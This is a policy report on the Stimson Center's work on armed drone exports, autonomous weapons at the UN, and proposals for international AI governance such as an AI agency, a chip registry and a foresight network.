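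Since then, US policy has favored sales. In April 2018 the Trump administration allowed manufacturers to sell armed drones directly to foreign governments and made extra monitoring of buyers optional. In July 2020, after years of lobbying by manufacturers, it unilaterally reinterpreted the missile regime to speed up exports (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The outgoing Biden administration made case-by-case reviews more flexible in January 2025 (Wilson and Swope 2025, *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*).

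In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. In August 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its export rules for drones with both civilian and military uses. According to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026), it raised the flight time at which national security controls apply from 30 minutes to three hours, but tightened controls on exports to some countries, especially those under sanctions.

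These changes fit the task force's wish to reduce unnecessary burdens on industry, but competition explains them better than Stimson's advice does. In 2014 the members could justify severe limits on armed drones partly because there were few foreign suppliers. China and Turkey have since supplied the market. The Washington Institute (2025) complained that the United States had restricted itself by reading the missile regime too strictly. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls even the 2025 change too timid and presents supplying selected partners with capable American drones and missiles as part of the solution.

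Others want to keep the regime's standards, which are widely regarded as effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The case for selling is strongest where a buyer would otherwise get a similar drone from China. But it has little bearing on whether that buyer will use the drone lawfully, which the 2015 principles were meant to ensure.

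### Military AI at the United Nations

The 2014 task force left autonomous weapons for a later study. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The members saw that militaries would want them because a drone that can continue alone remains useful when an enemy jams the link to its pilot. They also warned that autonomy could speed up the fighting and leave people less time to decide.

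In August 2019, Stimson held a two-day workshop on the wider subject at UN headquarters in New York with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stanley Center, an American peace and security organization. Switzerland paid for it. The participants came from governments, companies, universities and research institutes. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, the Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin and Wu Jinhuai of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association contributed papers.

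The organizers wanted industry to take part because private companies and universities were developing most of the technology, largely for civilian use. Diplomats who want to limit a weapon need to know what engineers can build and test. Companies can also refuse military work. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for software that analyzed drone video. Participants suggested adding private experts to the committees that review new weapons and developing a common vocabulary for engineers and officials.

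*The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, reports that participants disagreed on whether existing international law could cover every military use of AI. They also debated whether an attacker could use AI to corrupt command systems, including those that give early warning of nuclear attack. They worried less about lone attackers, who would struggle to use such tools on a large scale, than about an arms race in which governments hide their progress and deploy systems before testing them properly.

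Wu argued that automation would make the outcome of a war easier to predict, so states would fight only when they had a strong chance of winning. This would reduce war only if both sides made the same prediction, because if each government's software gave it good odds, both might choose to fight. Kozyulin feared combat too fast for people to control. Jennifer Spindel, who introduced the papers, recalled that American leaders changed their minds about attacking during the Cuban missile crisis, whereas a machine given orders in advance might carry them out anyway.

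The workshop ended with support for more talks at the UN and for several kinds of rules, from company standards to agreements between governments. Nobody had to commit to anything, which probably made it easier for American, Russian and Chinese experts to contribute, but it also left the dispute over existing law unresolved.

### A treaty, voluntary norms or existing law

*Bolstering Arms Control in a Contested Geopolitical Environment* (Moodie and Zhang, 2022) treated autonomous weapons as part of a wider decline in arms control. Michael Moodie, a Stimson fellow, had worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as had the Center's founders. Jerry Zhang was a master's student at Georgetown. They observed that the UN Conference on Disarmament had not reached a meaningful agreement in 20 years, and they wanted states to reinforce the existing arms control framework.

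The two main fears reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* are that AI could start a devastating war by error and that autonomous weapons could reach terrorists, criminals or warlords. These dangers need different remedies. Rival militaries could reduce the risk of accidental war by agreeing to keep people in control of certain decisions and by warning each other about tests. Such an agreement would do little to stop a militant group that buys small drones and adds its own software, so governments would also need to work with suppliers.

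Ten days before the brief appeared, the United States joined 69 other countries in a UN statement that favored "appropriate rules and measures" for autonomous weapons. The wording covered everything from good practices to limits, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all sign the statement.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition campaigns for a binding treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control over the use of force. The Vatican's UN representative argued in 2022 that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war if it separates the attack from human moral judgment. The United States and Russia have long maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. That law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive harm, whatever technology they use.

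Existing law is hard to apply when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake that nobody intended or could easily have foreseen. Prosecutors normally have to show that a person meant to commit a crime or knowingly took a grave risk. If a weapon misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, the programmer, the commander and the manufacturer may each have acted reasonably. Supporters of existing law can answer that commanders should not use a weapon whose behavior they cannot predict, but governments would still have to agree on how much testing is enough.

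Most of Stimson's proposals go beyond the status quo but stop short of a treaty. Its scholars favor norms, transparency and confidence-building measures, which rivals can accept before they agree on a definition of autonomy. Krepon took the same approach when he proposed a code of conduct for space. Such measures are easier to abandon than a treaty, as the Center's experience with drones shows. One president promised to publish casualty figures, and the next stopped publishing them. States can also leave treaties, as five European states decided to do in 2025 when fear of Russia led them to withdraw from the ban on antipersonnel mines.

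UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons work by consensus, and the expert group had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) seeks voluntary commitments. At its February 2026 meeting in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

### China and North Korea

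US officials increasingly describe AI as a race with China. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and an official defended the export change in September 2025 as a way to stop ceding the drone market to Turkey and China. Stimson's scholars hold different views of this rivalry.

Kelly Grieco and two colleagues in the grand strategy program treat the Chinese military threat as an urgent planning problem. In a December 2024 study, they modeled missile attacks on the runways of US air bases and estimated that China could keep American fighters from operating out of Japan for about the first 12 days of a war, and out of Guam for nearly two days. They doubted that more missile defense, dispersal and faster repairs would solve the problem, and recommended buying large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft that need no runway. China would try to jam the links to those aircraft,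 so the proposal raises the same argument for autonomy that the drone task force had noted a decade earlier.

Dan Grazier, a former Marine officer who leads the Center's work on defense reform, thinks Washington exaggerates the likelihood of such a war. In 2025 he and two coauthors argued that China is unlikely to invade Taiwan, because an amphibious assault would be extremely difficult and failure could be disastrous for China's leaders. The two studies are compatible, since one estimates what would happen in a war and the other how likely a war is, but they support different budgets and timetables. If Grazier is right, the Pentagon has more time to test autonomous weapons before deploying them and less reason to accept the risks of a race.

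In *First Among Equals* (2025), Emma Ashford, another scholar in the grand strategy program, rejects the idea of a new cold war between two blocs and expects a world with several centers of power. The drone trade fits her view fairly well. Turkey, a NATO member, became a leading drone exporter without waiting for the United States or China, and an agreement between those two countries would not bind it.

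Such an agreement would also leave out North Korea. The Stimson Center has published an analysis by Michael Barnhart of North Korea's use of AI in its cyber operations, economy and military. Hyuk Kim had earlier reviewed the country's scientific publications in a 2024 article for *38 North*, Stimson's website on North Korea. He found that researchers there had applied machine learning to a war-game simulation, and that some had worked with scholars in China. In March 2025 Kim Jong Un watched tests of attack drones that state media said were equipped with AI, but state media are poor evidence of how well those drones can find a target. The joint research is easier to document, and it gives outside governments a specific issue to raise with Beijing, because even academic exchanges could pass on technology that UN sanctions aim to block.

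## Proposals for UN governance of AI and the use of foresight

The Stimson Center's ideas for UN agreements on AI come mainly from its Global Governance, Justice and Security program, which Richard Ponzio directs. An agreement that covered Turkey and North Korea as well as the United States and China would probably have to go through the United Nations, because nearly every government has a seat there.

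The program coordinates the Global Governance Innovation Network, whose other members are Leiden University, the Academic Council on the United Nations System, and institutes in Brazil, Nigeria, India and Qatar. Its main publications are the Future of International Cooperation Reports, produced with the Doha Forum, and the annual Global Governance Innovation Reports. In 2023 and 2024 the program aimed much of this work at the September 2024 Summit of the Future, where UN members adopted the Pact for the Future and, as an annex, the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI. AI is only one of the program's subjects, and its *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) is mainly about carrying out the Pact and reforming the UN's work on peace and security.

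### An agency modeled on nuclear inspection

In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested a UN office for AI modeled on the IAEA. Three months later, the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023* called for a larger body, the International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IA2). Ponzio and his coauthors thought a small office might lack the agility, capacity and authority to coordinate other bodies.

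The agency would attract attention and money to AI regulation, advise on AI initiatives in the General Assembly and Security Council, and monitor whether companies follow agreed safety rules. It would also help states and regional bodies use AI for development, and share lessons among existing regulatory schemes. Only the monitoring resembles what nuclear inspectors do. The rest is ordinary work for a UN secretariat, so most of the agency would be less powerful and easier to create than its name suggests.

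It would apply three principles that Ponzio and his coauthors drew from eleven existing frameworks, including those of the OECD, UNESCO and the European Union. Safety covers accidents, such as a chatbot giving false answers, as well as deliberate misuse and failures of autonomous systems, with harms as severe as human extinction. Sustainability mainly means that the rules should last. Rules written for today's models soon go out of date, and the largest powers may ignore them or turn to whichever forum has the weakest requirements. Inclusion means that poorer countries help write the rules and share the benefits, since the risks will affect them anyway. These aims can conflict, because including more states usually slows a negotiation, while safety may require a new rule within months.

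Regulators also know less about AI than the companies they regulate. The 2023 plan therefore included an expert panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Scientists and people from industry would publish comprehensive reports and answer officials' technical questions quickly. The IPCC is a poor model for quick answers, since its last two full assessments came out more than eight years apart.

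The Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024* again proposed the agency, but made the panel a subsidiary of it and added an AI Chip Registry to the agency's tasks. The authors thanked Qatar's foreign ministry in both years.

The registry was the most important change. Anyone can copy software without leaving a trace, but training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies make and which fill large buildings. Inspectors could use a record of who owns the chips to find where large training runs are possible, much as they use nuclear records to find enriched uranium, but they could not learn from it what anyone was training. Ponzio and his coauthors don't specify which chips would count, who would report them or whether inspectors could visit.

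### Sharing AI with poorer countries

For development, the agency would work with the panel and a new Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would use money from member states and development programs to acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them. The Collaborative would follow the example of organizations such as Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

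Suppose a health ministry wants software that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The panel would assess how well such software works, and for which patients. The Collaborative would negotiate a license with a developer and ask local clinics what stops them from using it, which might be unreliable electricity rather than the price. The agency would watch for failures and warn other countries about them.

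The comparison with vaccines is limited because an AI service, unlike a dose already given, needs computing power and updates for as long as anyone uses it. The supplier can also raise the price or switch it off. The Collaborative would therefore need either permanent funding or models that countries can run themselves, but the proposal sets no budget.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The program goes further on autonomous weapons than most of the Center's scholars, who prefer voluntary norms. In the Stimson Center's 2024 report, it calls for a legally binding treaty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. States would negotiate the treaty through the General Assembly, beginning with a resolution in its disarmament committee. The Assembly can decide by vote, so a few states could not block the text as they can in the Geneva talks. But the states with the most advanced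 weapons could still refuse to join.

Ponzio and his coauthors also want an advisory board of humanitarian lawyers, military ethicists, engineers and religious leaders. They would limit autonomous weapons to the kinds of targets that similar remotely piloted weapons may attack. They traced how drafts of the Pact for the Future grew weaker on military AI. The first draft committed states to develop norms for it, while a later one committed them only to identify and address the risks.

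The Stimson Center's 2023 report suggested starting with a narrower ban, on autonomous nuclear weapons. It also introduced the "digital advocate," software inside an autonomous weapon that would make the weapon obey the laws of war even after it lost contact with its operators. Governments are unlikely to publish a weapon's source code, but they might publish the advocate's, which would give rivals some reason to trust it.

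A drone might lose its link and select a vehicle parked beside a hospital. The advocate should stop the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. But it would have to rely on the drone's own sensors, so if the drone mistook an ambulance for a missile truck, the advocate probably would too. An enemy who had read the published code could also learn how to disguise a real missile truck. The 2024 treaty proposal leaves out the idea of an advocate.

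### What the UN set up

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, issued its final report in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, the kind of office that Stimson had considered too weak. It did not recommend an agency, though its members thought states might need one if the risks became more serious. The Global Digital Compact called for the panel and the dialogue that same month. The General Assembly set up both, but no agency, in August 2025 and limited them to civilian uses of AI.

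The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel, which released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warns that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicize the evidence.

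The first dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw views converging:

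- AI can help development if governments weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

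Few governments would object to any of these, which helps explain the convergence and limits its value. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions, in which governments ranked capacity-building first while most other groups put safety first. IA2 was supposed to do both, but the rankings suggest that many states would welcome its development work more readily than its monitoring.

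In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. Tanner and colleagues report that, at a discussion later in July, some participants described Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI rules, while others found the talks abstract. Participants also pointed out that the panel has a three-year mandate, while the dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

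This mismatch supports Stimson's argument that a scientific panel needs a standing policy body to use its findings. But putting the panel under that body would make it less independent. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence for their assessments to be credible. The IPCC is not a subsidiary of the body that negotiates climate agreements, and it began work four years before governments adopted the UN climate convention. Scientists employed by an agency that also monitored companies and states would find it harder to stay free of political influence.

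### Who proposed a panel first

The UN panel resembles the one proposed in Stimson's 2023 report, which also recommended that the UN's advisory body work out the technical arrangements. In 2018 France and Canada had already announced an international panel on AI modeled on the IPCC, and that plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020.

In July 2023, two months before Stimson's 2023 report, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed a commission to build expert consensus on advanced AI. The same paper proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative to widen access to the technology, a year before Stimson used the name and basic design in its 2024 report. The agency also had a precedent, as OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. *International AI Institutions*, a review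 of such proposals, sorts them into seven models, starting with scientific consensus-building.

Stimson therefore can't take credit for the idea of a panel, but it may have helped keep diplomats' attention on it. Nudhara Yusuf, the network's executive coordinator, co-chaired a UN civil society conference in Nairobi in May 2024. Members of an AI coalition formed there contributed to consultations on the panel, according to the Stimson Center's 2024 report. A draft of the Compact that moved toward wording only Stimson had used would be better evidence of influence. The final arrangement left out the most distinctive part of Stimson's design, which was to place the panel under an agency.

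### The case against a single agency

Nuclear inspectors look for radioactive materials in plants that are hard to hide, while a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Ponzio and his coauthors accept this difference and point out that the IAEA usually knows when someone blocks its cameras, whereas a regulator may never learn that a company has developed AI outside the agreed rules. They also concede that the meaning of nonproliferation is less clear for AI.

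Their reply relies on the panel's expertise and, since 2024, on counting chips. According to UN panel figures reported by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. An agency could therefore use a chip registry to monitor most of this computing power with the consent of both governments, but very little without it. The registry would also become less useful if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips.

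That consent looks unlikely. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. China says it supports international cooperation but is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it.

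Another objection is that AI is too varied for one agency. Regulating a medical diagnosis system takes different knowledge from regulating a trading program, and health and financial regulators already have much of that knowledge. A new body would also take years to build. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and it opened in 1957, but its comprehensive inspections began only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970.

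Stimson responds that IA2 would coordinate existing bodies rather than replace them, and that without coordination companies and states will choose the forum with the weakest rules. This is persuasive on information sharing. But an agency that only coordinates could not stop a government from choosing weaker rules, and one that could would need powers that Washington has already rejected.

### Foresight and a lighter institution

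By March 2025 the network was proposing something easier to set up. It worked with the Center's Strategic Foresight Hub on a policy brief in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, 2025). The hub was part of the president's office, and its director, Julian Mueller-Kaler, was also the president's chief of staff. The Stockholm-based Global Challenges Foundation paid for the brief and, according to the brief, had no editorial role.

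In scenario planning, one method of strategic foresight, officials describe several futures and ask how a policy would do in each. Yusuf and colleagues mention a range from global cooperation on AI to a patchwork of national rules. The method can be applied to IA2, the agency Stimson proposed. With broad cooperation, states would register their chips and IA2 could monitor them. In a patchwork, the United States or China would refuse to register theirs, but a scientific panel could still publish its findings and poorer countries would still benefit from help in obtaining AI. A planner who thought both futures plausible would create the panel first, as the UN did.

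The brief also describes horizon scanning, or watching for early signs of change, such as a technical breakthrough or a gap in regulation. In backcasting, planners choose a desirable future and work backward. If they wanted every country to report large training runs by 2035, governments would need to agree several years earlier on how to measure those runs, and engineers would have to start designing the method before that. Planners can also hold structured discussions with experts, officials and civil society groups about which future they want.

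Foresight is hard to prove wrong because it does not predict one future. A fairer test is whether it changes decisions. Yusuf and colleagues cite foresight work by the governments of Finland and Singapore, but give no example of an AI policy that changed because of it.

Their survey of AI regulation found that some countries relied on voluntary guidance, some used existing law and others favoured comprehensive new laws. Brazil and Chile were moving toward comprehensive laws but had not yet passed their bills. Yusuf and colleagues thought Britain was moving that way too, and cited its AI Safety Institute. This is weak evidence, because the institute tests models and has no power to regulate them. The government had renamed it the AI Security Institute a month before the brief appeared.

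The brief treats AI as a global public good, partly because anyone with an internet connection can use it. Some free models are that accessible, but companies charge for their best systems and can refuse customers. Protection from a catastrophic AI accident is closer to a global public good, since it would benefit every country, including those that did nothing to provide it.

The main proposal is a Global AI Foresight Network of governments, businesses and researchers. Its members would share expertise, connect regulators who now work separately and help them adapt rules as the technology changes. The network would complement the UN's scientific panel, and each forum would keep its autonomy. In the 2024 plan, the Frontier AI Collaborative would have linked experts with the agency, IA2. The brief, published six months later, gives that role to the Foresight Network and mentions an "agile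 regulatory system" but not IA2.

A lighter institution is easier to accept partly because Yusuf and colleagues leave so much of its design undecided. They don't specify the network's host, budget, membership rules or timetable, or say who would have to respond to its scenarios. Membership matters most, because AI companies know the technology best and have the strongest interest in which futures governments prepare for. In a modest version, the network would have a small staff at the UN Futures Lab, which already promotes foresight across the organization, and would produce a set of scenarios before each global dialogue.

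Their second proposal is to turn the UN Trusteeship Council, which suspended its work in 1994 after the last trust territory became independent, into a forum that looks after shared resources and AI for future generations. This would be harder to carry out because the Council's purpose is written into the UN Charter. Changing that purpose would probably require an amendment, which two-thirds of UN members would have to ratify, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

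### The Security Council and the Responsible AI Fellowship

Allison Pytlak, who directs the Center's Cyber Program, discusses the Security Council in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Unlike the scientific panel and the dialogue, the Council can make decisions that bind every member state. It held its first debate on AI in July 2023. But each permanent member has a veto, and the United States, China and Russia are all developing military AI. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, so even existing sources of technical evidence are vulnerable. The Council is more likely to take up AI when it affects a particular conflict or sanctions program than to write general rules.

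The Responsible AI Fellowship tries to bring more countries into the discussion. Microsoft, its sponsor, started it with the Strategic Foresight Hub in 2023. In 2022 more than three-quarters of AI professionals were in North America, Europe and East Asia, according to the Stimson Center's 2023 report. The first fellows came from countries including Nigeria, Chile, Sri Lanka and Kyrgyzstan. They discussed how AI affects their societies, and Microsoft said in 2024 that it would share videos and proposals from their work. They could point out problems that developers elsewhere miss, such as a chatbot that performs badly in a local language. But the fellowship gives them no formal role in international negotiations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits with heads of state on the AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues.
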